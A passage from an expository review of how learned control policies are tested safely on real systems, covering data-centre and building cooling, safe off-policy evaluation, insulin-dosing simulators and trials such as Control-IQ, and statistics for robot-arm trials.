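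Google relied on eight safeguards. The policy discards actions whose effects it can't predict with confidence, and the plant's own controller checks every instruction against a second set of limits. If the policy breaks a limit, the system automatically falls back to a neutral state. Operators can also return control to the plant's ordinary rules at any time. Google also confined the policy to a narrow operating range, which gave up some of the possible savings. Energy efficiency was 12% better than the historical baseline when autonomous control started and about 30% better nine months later, but this comparison can't separate the policy's effect from other changes at the plants.

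According to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026), critics objected that the 40% claim lacked peer review and that others couldn't reproduce it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) doesn't count Google's controller as confirmed reinforcement learning, because public sources don't rule out a simpler kind of predictive control.

### Three months in two buildings

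The most detailed public account of such a test, *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022), concerns ordinary buildings. The researchers used an algorithm similar to Google's at a university and at a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. Each test lasted three months and alternated daily between the learned policy and the existing control rules, so that both ran under similar weather and demand. The researchers ignored the first two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The learned policy used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other.

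The policy had to stay within 59 limits on its actions and 24 on the resulting sensor readings. At each step it evaluated up to 100,000 permitted combinations of settings, using ten neural networks to predict what each would do. It discarded any combination that might push a reading past its limit, with a larger safety margin the more the networks' predictions differed. If it broke a limit by too much, or found no permitted action, the building went back to the old rules. The researchers or the building-management company, Trane, could also switch the policy off, but only Trane could switch it on again.

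Energy use is easier to measure in a short test than the risk of serious failure, because every hour gives a reading. The learned policy was in control for about 45 days at each site, or 90 in total. Even if those days counted as independent runs and none had a serious failure, the upper confidence bound on the failure rate would be 3.3% per day, or about one failure a month. The policy was also retrained every day, and engineers fixed software faults during the test, so the measured savings come from a series of policies. The researchers couldn't tell which of their design choices had helped, because each comparison would have required running two versions side by side through a range of weather.

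Some newer results come from working data centres. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* cites energy savings of 14–21% at one, using a policy learned from old records. But *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that evidence from real deployments hasn't kept up with the algorithms. *LC-Opt* (2025), which offers a simulator for liquid-cooled supercomputers, says developing new controllers on a live machine is infeasible and too expensive. It proposes moving from simulation to hardware tests, then to "shadow mode", and finally to supervised control of a non-critical part of the plant. In shadow mode, the policy computes decisions from live sensor data, but nobody carries them out. This is safe, but it can't show how the plant would have responded to them.

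### Why the old records weren't enough

Luo and colleagues had most of a year of records from the old control rules, about ten times as much data as their own policy produced. But the rules were deterministic and many settings never changed, so a model trained on the records could predict energy use from the weather and the load without using the settings. It didn't learn how the number of condenser pumps affects energy use, although the pumps use a lot of power. The researchers eventually trained only on data from the learned policy, which was designed to try something uncertain in 5% of its decisions.

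A simulator can fill some of the gap. *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning* (Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues, 2022) presents one and checks it against data from a large cooling system, but Luo and colleagues had no accurate simulator of their own plants. Without one, somebody has to try new settings on real equipment. *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) describes a data-centre controller that first varied fan speeds and water flow at random, within safe limits, to learn how the temperature responded. Random variation is a reasonable way to learn about a plant in general, but an engineer who wants to evaluate one particular policy can gather data more efficiently.

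Suppose a new policy chooses between two settings each day. It chooses the normal setting with probability 0.9, which saves 1 unit of energy, and an aggressive setting with probability 0.1, which saves 10. Its average saving is 1.9 units a day, but the engineer doesn't know that. If she runs the policy itself to estimate the average, she needs 729 days to get a standard error of 0.1, because the variance of a day's saving is 7.29. Most of her uncertainty comes from how many aggressive days occur during the test.

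She can do better by using the aggressive setting on 45% of days and applying importance weights. A normal day then counts as 1 × 0.9/0.55 = 1.64 and an aggressive day as 10 × 0.1/0.45 = 2.22. Both are close to the true average, so the variance drops to 0.085, and nine days are enough. The ideal share of aggressive days is 53%, which makes every day count as exactly 1.9. She would have to know both savings already to find that share, so practical methods start with estimates from old records. If the estimates are wrong, the result is less precise but still correct on average, as long as she sometimes tries every setting that contributes to the target policy's average.

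### A limit based on the target policy

The drawback is that informative settings may be harmful. Chen, Liu and Zhang (2024), in *Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation with Safety Constraint for Reinforcement Learning*, use cooling as an example, noting that a policy designed only to be informative might overheat the plant. They look for the most informative policy whose cost stays within a limit. If π is the target policy, μ the data-gathering policy, r the reward and c the cost of an action, they choose μ to

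minimise the variance of [π(a)/μ(a)] × r(a), subject to E_μ[c] ≤ (1 + ε) × E_π[c]

where E_μ and E_π are averages under the two policies. With ε = 0, the data-gathering policy may cost no more per run than the target does, and with ε = 1 it may cost twice as much. The target itself always satisfies the limit, so the best permitted policy is at least as informative as the target.

In a run with many decisions, an early action also affects how uncertain the later rewards are. Chen and colleagues therefore work backwards from the last step, including the later uncertainty in each action's contribution. They apply the cost limit separately in every state at every step, which is stricter than limiting the average cost of the whole run.

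In the two-setting example, suppose that a normal day causes 1 unit of wear and an aggressive day 5, so the target policy costs 1.4 a day on average. The most informative policy under each limit then gives these results:

| Limit | Share of aggressive days | Variance | Days for a standard error of 0.1 | Cost per day | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0 | 10% | 7.29 | 729 | 1.4 | 1,021 |
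| ε = 0.5 | 27.5% | 1.14 | 115 | 2.1 | 242 |
| ε = 1 | 45% | 0.085 | 9 | 2.8 | 25 |

The number of days the test needs is proportional to the variance, so the total wear is proportional to the variance times the wear per day. Doubling the permitted wear per day cuts the total by a factor of about forty. The strictest daily limit causes the most wear over the whole test, even though it protects the plant best on any one day. With only two settings, it also leaves the engineer no better way to gather the data than running the target policy itself.

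### When a stricter limit reduces total harm

The result depends on the expensive setting being the informative one. Suppose instead that savings on normal days vary with a standard deviation of 3, and that an aggressive day causes 50 units of wear. Much of the uncertainty now comes from normal days, so extra aggressive days add wear but little information. Under the same three limits, the engineer needs 1,539, 1,228 and 1,132 days. The total cost rises from about 9,100 to 10,900 and then 13,400 as the limit loosens, so the strictest limit is now the least harmful overall.

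Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in their experiments, all of which were simulated. They used two sizes of a grid world, in which a program moves around a square grid, and five simulated robots. For comparison they included an earlier method, by two of the same researchers, that minimises variance without any cost limit. Their own method used ε = 0. The table shows costs as a percentage of the cost of running the target policy, with total cost measured at equal precision:

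| Task | Cost per run, no limit | Cost per run, ε = 0 | Total cost, no limit | Total cost, ε = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 1,000 states | 160% | 86% | 74% | 47% |
| Grid, 27,000 states | 159% | 85% | 77% | 49% |
| Ant | 140% | 90% | 114% | 75% |
| Hopper | 152% | 93% | 82% | 55% |
| Double pendulum | 140% | 88% | 101% | 68% |
| Pendulum | 174% | 96% | 62% | 43% |
| Walker | 149% | 95% | 103% | 69% |

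The limit reduced the total cost in all seven tasks. In three of them, the method without a limit had a higher total cost than running the target. In the grids, this is probably because Chen and colleagues generated the rewards and costs at random, so high-cost moves were no more informative than low-cost ones. For the robots, the cost was the size of the motor commands, only a rough stand-in for danger. None of the experiments simulated a cooling plant, where the settings that save the most energy may well be closest to overheating.

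An engineer who wants to measure the harm itself needs about the same number of failures whichever policy she uses to gather the data. In the earlier cut-in example, weighting reduced the number of runs, but the tester still needed 100 simulated crashes for a standard error of 10%. To measure how often a policy overheats the servers with the same precision, the engineer would need about a hundred real overheatings. (By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the mean square of the weighted estimate multiplied by the failures per run can't fall below the square of the true failure rate, so the total is roughly 100 or more as long as failures stay uncommon in the test.) A looser limit would let her finish sooner, and with ε = 0 she would gain nothing over running the target policy.

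Minimising total harm is also the wrong goal if a single run can do irreparable damage. Nine days at 2.8 units of harm a day are better than 729 days at 1.4 only if harm adds up, and heat damage often doesn't. A server may run for years in a slightly warm room but fail on one very hot afternoon. And if each run involved a different patient, the test with the lower total would expose nine people to twice the risk so that hundreds of others needn't take part, which a doctor couldn't justify to the nine by the lower total alone.

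### Safer than what?

Chen and colleagues write that with ε = 0 their data-gathering policies are "guaranteed to be safer than the target policy". The guarantee is useful to someone who was going to run the target policy anyway, but the engineer is testing it partly because she doesn't know whether it is safe. If the target policy would overheat the plant once a week, a data-gathering policy that also overheats it once a week satisfies the limit.

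The limit is deliberately relative. A fixed limit on cost may rule out every policy, whereas the target policy always satisfies a limit based on its own cost. This makes the mathematics easier, but a fixed limit that no policy can meet would be useful to the engineer, because it would show that she can't run this test safely and needs a simulator or a different plant.

The guarantee also assumes the engineer knows what each action costs. Chen and colleagues estimate the costs from old records, and their experiments used 1,000 runs by 30 policies of varying quality. Records from a plant with fixed rules would be far less varied, so the estimates would be worst for settings nobody had tried. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail with too few records and recommend running the target policy instead, which brings back the original danger.

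Finally, the limit applies to the average damage. A setting that always causes 1 unit of damage has the same average as one that causes 1,000 units once in a thousand runs and none otherwise. A short test would probably not reveal the difference, and neither would the records it started from.

### A safety budget

Mukherjee, Hanna and Nowak (2024), in *SaVeR*, compare the data-gathering policy with a policy already known to be safe, such as a plant's existing control rules. They give each run a safety score, where higher is safer. After every run, the total expected score so far must be at least (1 − α) times what the safe policy would have scored over the same number of runs, so a smaller α makes the test more cautious.

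Suppose the old rules score 10 per day and α is 0.1, so the test must average at least 9. Each day under the old rules adds 1 to a safety budget. An experimental day that scores 4 uses up 5, so it takes five ordinary days to offset it. If the target policy itself scored 4 every day, a limit like Chen and colleagues' with ε = 0 would allow every day of the test to score 4, whereas SaVeR would allow one day in six.

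The engineer doesn't know the score of an experimental policy beforehand, so SaVeR uses a cautious estimate from the runs so far. If the budget is negative, it runs the safe policy. Otherwise it gathers data, at first by exploring widely to learn the safety scores and later by favouring actions whose rewards are uncertain and matter to the target policy. SaVeR checks the budget before each run but doesn't check whether that run might exceed it, so one bad run can push the total below the limit until enough ordinary runs make up for it. This may be acceptable if a bad run only adds wear to a pump, but not if it could destroy a chiller, because later runs can't undo that damage.

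Sometimes no method can gather data both safely and efficiently. In Mukherjee and colleagues' example, the safe action has a safety score of 0.5, a second action scores 0.5 + α, and a third scores 0. The rewards of the first two have a variance of only 0.001, while the third's variance is 0.25, so almost everything worth learning is about the unsafe action. If α is 0.1 and the target policy uses all three equally often, a tester with no safety limit should spend about 89% of her runs on the third action. The limit allows at most 25%, so she needs more than three times as many runs for the same precision. She can still get an answer, but even a method that knew all the variances in advance would need those extra runs.

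Mukherjee and colleagues exclude such cases by assumption and compare SaVeR with an ideal safe method that knows how much each reward varies. The squared error of both methods falls roughly as 1/n, where n is the amount of data. The gap between them shrinks faster, as 1/n^1.5 (ignoring logarithms), while the gap between running the target policy and the ideal method shrinks only as 1/n. If SaVeR and the target policy both had a squared error 20% above the ideal after 100 runs, then after 10,000 runs SaVeR's would be about 2% above it and the target policy's would still be 20% above it. The guarantee is somewhat weaker than this example suggests, because it compares SaVeR with an upper bound on the ideal method's error and applies only once there is enough data.

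In simulated tests, SaVeR had a lower error than a simpler method that runs the target policy when the budget allows and the safe policy when it doesn't. The tests included a choice among 11 actions, another among 30 based on real film ratings, a decision tree with 15 states and a grid with 16 squares. The researchers report that SaVeR stayed within its safety limit in all of them. These problems are tiny compared with controlling a plant that has thousands of sensors.

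The theory also makes assumptions that a cooling plant meets only in part. The safe policy must be deterministic and have a known safety score, which suits a plant whose fixed rules have run for years. However, the old rules in Luo and colleagues' buildings sometimes broke the limits set for the learned policy, because some of those limits were too tight. The tester must also know how likely each action is to lead to each next state, but how the plant responds to new settings is much of what the engineer is trying to find out. Finally, the theory assumes there is only one route to any state, whereas a cooling plant can reach the same temperature in many ways. SaVeR did well on the grid, which also breaks the one-route assumption, but its error guarantee doesn't cover such cases.

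## Insulin dosing: simulated patients, then small supervised trials

A single large overdose of insulin can kill a patient within hours. Researchers therefore cannot offset a risky dose with several ordinary ones, the way a cooling engineer can keep the average damage low by following a risky day with several ordinary days.

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that moves glucose from the blood into cells, so they take it by injection or through a pump. In an automated system, a sensor under the skin estimates glucose every few minutes, an algorithm (the policy) calculates the dose, and a pump delivers it. The algorithm is designed to keep glucose within a target range, usually 70 to 180 milligrams per decilitre of blood (mg/dl). Too much insulin pushes glucose below this range, and a severe low can cause confusion, seizures, unconsciousness and death. Too little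 leaves glucose high, which damages the eyes, kidneys and blood vessels over years. If insulin delivery stops altogether, acids called ketones build up within hours or days, and the resulting diabetic ketoacidosis can also kill.

Insulin delivered under the skin keeps working for hours, and nobody can take back a dose. Developers therefore test a dosing algorithm on simulated patients, then on volunteers in clinics, before letting people use it at home.

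### Three hundred simulated patients

In January 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted the UVA/Padova simulator, from the universities of Virginia and Padova, in place of animal trials for insulin-dosing algorithms. Its developers, Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues (2009), report in *In Silico Preclinical Trials* that three months later the FDA allowed a human trial of an algorithm based only on simulated tests.

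The simulator contains 100 virtual adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. Each is a set of equations for how food, insulin and the liver affect blood glucose, with 26 adjustable quantities, such as how strongly insulin acts. The developers chose these quantities so that the 300 patients vary about as much as real ones do, a range that a few laboratory animals can't cover. Separate models add the sensor's delays and errors and the slow absorption of insulin from under the skin. The tester sets the times and sizes of meals and connects her algorithm. A simulated day takes less than two seconds, according to the review *Diabetes Technology*, so one computer could run all 300 patients for a year in about two and a half days.

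She can also simulate failures that no ethics committee would allow in a trial. Kovatchev and colleagues simulated a pump that jams at its maximum rate of 150 units an hour. A patient unusually sensitive to insulin, who started at 110 mg/dl, reached 70 after 37.5 minutes. By then the pump had delivered about 94 units, twice what an average simulated adult needs in a day. A patient with low sensitivity took more than two hours to reach 70. A designer can use these times to work out how soon an alarm has to sound. *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* lists other rare dangers that researchers simulate, including lost sensor data, failed communication and meals that the user doesn't announce.

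To validate the simulator, the developers checked that the drop in glucose from extra insulin varied as much among simulated patients as among real ones. They also reproduced glucose records from a trial in children and from experiments that induced moderate lows in adults. For the sensor model, they used data from 56 real sensors on 28 patients. Errors exceeded 30 mg/dl in 2.3% of the real readings and 2.8% of the simulated ones. In the simulator, one type of algorithm gave too much insulin after meals and caused lows a few hours later, as researchers had already seen in people. These checks were sensible, but none compared how often lows occurred under automated dosing in the simulator and in real patients.

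Human trials showed that the simulator was too optimistic, because real patients had lows much more often than simulated ones, as Visentin, Dalla Man and colleagues (2014) report in *The University of Virginia/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Matches the Glucose Traces*. Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues (2014), in *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*, describe a revised version that better models glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose, and how insulin acts when glucose is already low. In that version, the same meal still had the same effect at breakfast, lunch and dinner, as *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* notes. Visentin, Campos-Náñez and colleagues (2018) present a later version in which sensitivity to insulin varies over the day. The simulator still leaves out physical activity, according to *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy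 for type 1 diabetes patients subjected to aerobic physical activity*, although exercise is a common cause of lows.

The simulator's developers wrote that the FDA had accepted it for certain preclinical experiments, and that good results in simulation don't guarantee good results in people. Many later papers describe the simulator less carefully, as "FDA-approved".

### From the clinic to the home

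In a clinic study, staff measure the volunteer's blood glucose, can switch off the pump and have sugar at hand, so a bad dose seldom does lasting harm. But few people can live in a clinic for long. Toffanin, Messori and colleagues designed a new controller drawing on more than 5,000 hours of automated dosing at several research centres, equivalent to about seven months of continuous use by one person. Even if no severe low had occurred in that time, the upper confidence bound would be about five severe lows per user per year.

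Home studies provide more hours of use, but without staff present. Thabit, Elleri and colleagues (2015), in *Unsupervised home use of an overnight closed‐loop system over 3–4 weeks*, pooled studies in which 24 adults and 16 adolescents used automated dosing while they slept. Forty people for three or four weeks makes roughly a thousand nights. If none of those nights included a severe low, the upper bound on their rate would fall to about one per user per year. *Feasibility of Long-Term Closed-Loop Control*, by Kovatchev, Cheng and colleagues, describes a six-month trial of round-the-clock dosing that had already begun in the summer of 2014.

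These studies tested different algorithms, so researchers could not simply add up their hours. Each study gave them some reason to think the next, less supervised one would be tolerable. Five episodes of severe low blood sugar a year would be unacceptable in a product but manageable in a clinic, where a nurse can treat each one within minutes.

### What the Control-IQ trial could exclude

Control-IQ is a dosing algorithm that runs on a pump from Tandem Diabetes Care. Brown, Kovatchev and Beck (2019) led a 26-week trial of it with 168 people aged 14 to 71 at seven US university centres. They randomly assigned 112 people to Control-IQ and 56 to a pump and sensor without automated dosing. Time in the target glucose range rose from 61% to 71% with Control-IQ and stayed at 59% in the other group. Adjusted for differences between the groups, the gain was 11 percentage points, or 2.6 hours a day.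 Control-IQ users also spent 13 minutes less per day below the range than the other group.

Nobody in either group had severe low blood sugar, which the researchers defined as an episode in which the patient needed help because of altered consciousness. One Control-IQ user developed ketoacidosis after a failure of the infusion set, the tubing that carries insulin from the pump into the body.

The glucose result is well supported. The typical Control-IQ user supplied more than 4,000 hours of sensor readings, and *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy in type 1 diabetes*, which combines seven randomised trials, finds a similar gain of 11.75 points.

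The absence of severe lows is much weaker evidence. The 112 users contributed 20,571 days, or about 56 patient-years. The zero-failure upper bound is 3 divided by the patient-years, or about 5.3 severe lows per 100 patient-years. The trial therefore couldn't exclude a rate of 5 per 100, at which 100,000 users would have 5,000 severe lows a year. All the patients completed the trial, so none died, but the same bound applies to deaths, and evidence that the death rate is far below 5% a year has to come from outside the trial.

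The bound is also almost exactly the rate these patients had before the trial. Six of the 112 had had at least one severe low in the previous year, which is 5.4 per 100 patient-years if each had only one. The absence of severe lows during the trial is therefore only weak evidence that they became rarer, and the randomised comparison doesn't strengthen it, because the comparison group had none either.

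Brown and colleagues calculated that 123 patients would be enough to detect an improvement in glucose control, but raised the number to 168 to assess safety more fully. Without the extra patients, the best possible bound on the rate of severe lows would have been about 7.3 per 100 patient-years instead of 5.3. A bound of 1 would have required about 600 Control-IQ users to go six months without a severe low.

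### When to stop a trial

The patients in a trial can't see how the others are doing, and the researchers may want their device to succeed. Many trials therefore have an independent safety board, as this one did. The board follows the results and can advise the researchers to pause or stop the trial. Before the trial starts, the researchers write a stopping rule that sets how much harm would justify stopping it.

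Choosing the stopping rule involves the same trade-off as allowing failures in a test. Suppose a board would accept an algorithm that causes 2 severe lows per 100 patient-years but not one that causes 20. In a trial the size of Control-IQ's, a rule to stop at the first severe low would end 68% of trials of the acceptable algorithm. A rule to stop at the third would end only about 10% of them. It would usually stop a trial of the unacceptable algorithm after about seven weeks, with three severe lows instead of the eleven or so in a full trial. But those three people would still have been hurt, whereas a limit on the size of each dose might have prevented even the first injury.

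Researchers can also suspend automated dosing before anyone is seriously harmed. They did this in the Control-IQ trial in March 2019, after finding a software error that in some circumstances cut off insulin for up to several hours or gave a wrong dose when delivery restarted. The error had caused no serious harm. The suspension affected 33 patients for a median of 14 days, until they could install a corrected version at home.

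It does weaken the safety record, though. The last patients joined in October 2018, so their 26 weeks ended in early April 2019, and fewer than four of the 56 patient-years can have come after the suspension began. A tester who restarted the count after every repair would discard almost all of them. Restarting may be too strict for a small correction in otherwise unchanged software, but keeping the earlier patient-years means relying on an engineer's judgement that the repair introduced no new fault.

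Regulators face this problem with every update. Since the end of 2022, US law has let a manufacturer submit its device with a plan that lists the changes it may make later and how it will test each one. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. This works well for anything a short test can measure, such as time in range. But if an update doubled the rate of severe lows from 2 to 4 per 100 patient-years, a short test would probably miss it.

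### After approval

Monitoring people who use a device after it goes on sale can supply the patient-years that a trial lacks. In *Real-World Use of Control-IQ Technology*, Graham, Mueller and colleagues followed 3,157 new Control-IQ users for a year with monthly questionnaires, under an FDA programme for devices already on sale. Adults had 9.8 episodes of severe low blood sugar per 100 patient-years, and children had 9.3.

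These rates are nearly twice the trial's upper bound. If the trial's patients had been having severe lows at the adult rate, the chance of seeing none would have been only about 0.4%, so the two groups probably differed. The trial's patients had four scheduled visits and five phone calls, and 83% of them (or their parents, for the younger ones) had at least a bachelor's degree. In the surveillance study, most people who already owned a Tandem pump installed the new software at home and trained themselves online. The bound was correct for closely followed volunteers at university clinics but too low for ordinary customers.

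A trial in younger children had already suggested a higher rate. *Improvement in Glucometric Outcomes After Control-IQ Initiation in Pediatric and Adolescent Type 1 Diabetes Patients* reports two severe lows among 68 Control-IQ users aged 2 to 6 in 13 weeks, or about 12 per 100 patient-years, though two events are too few for a precise estimate. Rates of ketoacidosis were similar in the adult trial and the surveillance study. The trial's single case amounts to 1.8 per 100 patient-years, compared with 1.5 for adults and 1.9 for children in the surveillance study.

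Graham and colleagues, several of whom worked for Tandem, stress that severe lows were much rarer than in an earlier survey of people with type 1 diabetes, where adults had about 29 per 100 patient-years. The difference is encouraging if the groups are comparable, but nobody assigned people to them at random. The researchers also followed up reports of harm and discarded 1,194 questionnaires whose events didn't meet their definitions, whereas the older figures came from patients' own answers. But the older survey asked only about seizures and loss of consciousness, and this narrower definition should have lowered its rate.

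Automatic uploads cover more people but can miss the worst outcomes. Breton and Kovatchev (2021), in *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology*, analysed 9,451 users who all had more than a year of data after starting the system. Their analysis would therefore leave out anyone who quit after a frightening night in the third month.

### A policy learned from hospital records

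Control-IQ follows rules that engineers designed. In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested RL-DITR, a learned policy that recommends insulin injections for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. In this disease, the body still makes some insulin but responds poorly to it.

The researchers used records of 12,981 patients at Chinese hospitals to train two neural networks. The first, a patient model, predicts how glucose will respond to a dose. The second, the policy, learned partly by trial and error on the patient model and partly by imitating the doctors' doses. Imitation keeps the policy close to doses that doctors have given, where the records are most informative. The patient model's predictions were off by 38 mg/dl on average, about a third of the width of the target range, so a patient predicted to be at a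 comfortable 100 could easily be below 70.

On old records, the policy's doses differed from the doctors' by 1.1 units on average. The policy imitated the doctors well, but this is little evidence that the differences would help patients. The researchers also found that patients whose doses were close to the recommendations had better glucose control, but in the sepsis records, even a policy that chose doses at random produced this kind of pattern.

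Wang and colleagues then compared the policy with 15 doctors on 40 past cases, using an expert panel's doses as the standard. The policy's doses differed from the panel's by 1.18 units on average, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors, 1.27 for those with intermediate experience and 0.95 for senior ones. In cases from a second hospital, experts who didn't know the source of each plan preferred the policy's to the treating doctor's about 65% of the time. These comparisons measured agreement with experts rather than patients' health, because no patient received a dose as a result of them.

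Only the last step was a treatment trial. For five days, the system recommended insulin doses for sixteen patients, and doctors decided whether to accept each recommendation. Average glucose fell from 200 mg/dl on the first day to 155 mg/dl on the last, and time in the target range rose from 61% to 86%. No patient had severe hypoglycemia. But the trial had no comparison group, and ordinary care would probably have lowered glucose too, because the patients had been admitted to get their glucose under control and were eating hospital meals.

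With 16 patients and no severe lows, the upper bound on the share who would have one within five days is 17%. That bound applies only to the policy under the doctors' supervision. The doctors accepted 90.2% of the recommendations, and if any would have caused a severe low, they were probably among the 9.8% that the doctors rejected. The supervising driver in a test car hides the software's errors in the same way. Wang and colleagues call the trial a proof of concept and ask for larger randomised ones. A trial of glucose control, at least, needn't be huge, since Brown and colleagues calculated that 123 patients would be enough.

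Some learned controllers for type 1 diabetes are at an earlier stage. Taku, Gupta and Singhal (2026), in *Personalized Type 1 Diabetes Management*, set out to learn individual doses from glucose-monitor data. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* adds a limiter to a learned policy and tests it on ten simulated adults and ten simulated children. The simulated patients come from Simglucose, a free program that reimplements the 2008 version of the UVA/Padova simulator, which produced too few episodes of low blood glucose. A policy trained there by trial and error may learn to dose aggressively, because aggressive doses seldom cause low blood glucose in the simulator.

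### How much simulated patients can replace

The case for replacing animal tests with simulation is strong, because a handful of animals can't represent the range of human patients and a simulator can repeat a dangerous test any number of times. Simulation has cut the time from design to human testing from years to months, according to Colmegna, Toffanin and colleagues (2022), in *Recent Advances in Computer Simulation for Diabetes Treatment and Care*. It also spares volunteers from algorithms that would obviously have failed. The simulator's errors did limited damage because the next people to use the algorithm were in a clinic with staff watching them.

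That protection would disappear if simulation replaced the clinic stage as well. Human trials revealed that the simulator produced too few episodes of low glucose. In the Control-IQ trial, infusion set faults caused the ketoacidosis and almost all the other reported episodes of high glucose or ketones, and a software error in the product forced the suspension. A model of human metabolism would not normally include either kind of fault. Clinic studies also cause fairly little harm, so skipping them would prevent little.

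In its 2023 guidance on computer models in device applications, the FDA asks for stronger evidence that a model is credible when a decision depends more on the model and when a mistake would do more harm. A small change to an algorithm that thousands of people already use might reasonably go from simulation straight to a monitored home study, because researchers can compare the simulator's predictions for the old version with what happened to its users. A newly learned policy has no such record, and it may choose doses for which nobody has checked the simulator.

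## Robot arms: what a few dozen trials can show

A robot arm that drops a mug in a laboratory seldom hurts anyone, and it can try again once somebody puts the mug back. Labour and time therefore limit the number of runs more than danger does. Many policies for such arms learn by imitating recordings of people steering the arm by remote control. To test whether a change improves a policy, researchers usually run the old and new versions a few dozen times each on a real arm.

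### One trial

A careful trial takes a lot of work. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Toyota Research Institute's LBM Team, 2025) compared policies trained on hundreds of tasks with policies trained on a single one. The tasks ranged from putting a kiwi in the centre of a table to coring and slicing an apple. Before each trial, an operator moved the objects until a live camera image matched an overlaid picture of the required starting scene. The policy then ran until the operator ended the trial. The operator also answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the robot had grasped the apple or dropped it, and then rebuilt the same scene for the next policy.

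The operators didn't know which policy was running. The policies took turns on each starting scene in random order, so that a change in the lighting, for example, wouldn't favour one of them. Other staff later rechecked about 27% of the nearly 2,700 runs and disagreed with the recorded success or failure in 2.3% of those they checked. Such errors hardly matter when a policy succeeds about half the time, but they would outnumber the real failures of a policy that fails 1% of the time.

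Failed trials make testing more expensive. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI*, a survey of learning robots, that a failed attempt may damage an object or leave the robot in a position from which it can't continue. Somebody then has to repair or reset the robot, and a repaired gripper may not behave quite as it did before.

Robot policies usually get 10 to 60 trials per setting, according to *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025). The Toyota team ran 50 trials on real robots for each combination of task, policy and test condition, 1,800 in all, and more than 47,000 in simulation. If each trial takes five minutes including the reset, 1,800 trials would take one operator 150 hours, or nearly four working weeks.

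At that price, laboratories can't easily repeat a test that went wrong. After its trials, the Toyota team discovered that a coding error had scaled some of the training data incorrectly. Because of the cost, the team didn't repeat the real trials and instead checked the error's effect with a smaller experiment in simulation. Snyder and colleagues did repeat one experiment, because the arm hadn't received the policies' rotation commands correctly during more than 500 trials.

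### What small counts mean

If a policy succeeds in eight of ten trials, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is about 49% to 94% by Wilson's method, a standard one for small samples. With 25 successes in 50 trials, it is about 37% to 63%. The exact method gives slightly wider intervals, and even with twenty successes in twenty trials, its lower end is 83%.

Comparing two policies is harder still, because chance affects both results. The table shows how many trials each policy needs for an 80% chance of detecting an improvement over a policy that succeeds 60% of the time, using a two-sided test at the 5% level:

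| Success rate of the better policy | Trials needed per policy | Chance of detecting the difference with 50 trials each |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 1,471 | 8% |
| 70% | 356 | 18% |
| 80% | 82 | 59% |
| 90% | 32 | 95% |

At five minutes a trial, telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 59 hours for the two policies together. A laboratory that runs 20 trials of each would miss the difference about nine times in ten. It might then drop a useful improvement, or keep trying small changes until one looks good by luck. The Toyota team warns of a significant risk that many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise. It got clearer results by combining trials from several tasks and making the tasks hard enough that policies would succeed about half the time.

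Even a clear result may apply only to the policies that were tested. Training involves chance, so a second policy trained in the same way on the same data may be better or worse. The Toyota team's intervals don't include this variation, because measuring it would require training and testing many such policies. In one experiment, Snyder and colleagues tested each policy ten times from each of five starting scenes. Those 50 trials are good evidence of how the policy performs from those five scenes, but weaker evidence of how it would perform from other scenes.

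### Stopping when the answer is clear

A tester doesn't know beforehand how many trials she needs, because that depends on the difference between the two policies. If she checks the results as they come in and stops once the difference is statistically significant, she raises her risk of a false alarm, because an ordinary test allows a 5% chance of one each time she looks. When the policies are equally good, five evenly spaced looks give her about a 14% chance of declaring a winner, and fifty give her about 32%. This happens because the lead drifts by chance and she stops when it happens to be large. Adding trials to a test that just missed significance causes the same problem.

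A valid stopping rule keeps the total chance of a false alarm at 5%, however often the tester checks the results. STEP, a rule proposed by Snyder and colleagues, does this by limiting how much of that 5% can be used at each stage. The tester first sets a maximum number of trials, say 50 per policy. The total chance of a false alarm may then be at most 0.1% after the first trial of each policy, 0.2% after the second, and so on up to 5%. A computer works out in advance which pairs of success counts allow the tester to stop within these limits. Early on, only a very lopsided result is enough to stop.

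Snyder and colleagues tried the rule on real arms:

| Task | Success rates over all trials | Trials run per setting | STEP could stop after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel, less and more training | 56% and 92% | 50 | 19 |
| Cleaning up a spill, unfamiliar and familiar objects | 28% and 80% | 50 | 8 |
| Putting a carrot on a plate, two different policies | 68% and 76% | 100 | No decision |

The stopping rule saved most of the trials when the difference between policies was large. The carrot task compared two openly available policies, Octo and OpenVLA. If their true success rates matched the observed ones, telling them apart would take an estimated 500 trials per policy. No stopping rule can avoid this, because the results of two such similar policies overlap too much.

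STEP's reported saving of up to 32% in trials is relative to other valid stopping rules. In a simulated comparison across three tasks, STEP needed 392 trials per policy, while two other rules needed 554 and 578, and a fixed plan would have used 1,500.

STEP treats every trial as either a success or a failure, so a policy that almost finishes the task scores no better than one that never moves. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extend the approach to partial scores between 0 and 1. Their method works like a series of bets that the new policy is better. The tester starts with a capital of 1, and after each pair of trials she updates it:

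new capital = old capital × [1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀)]

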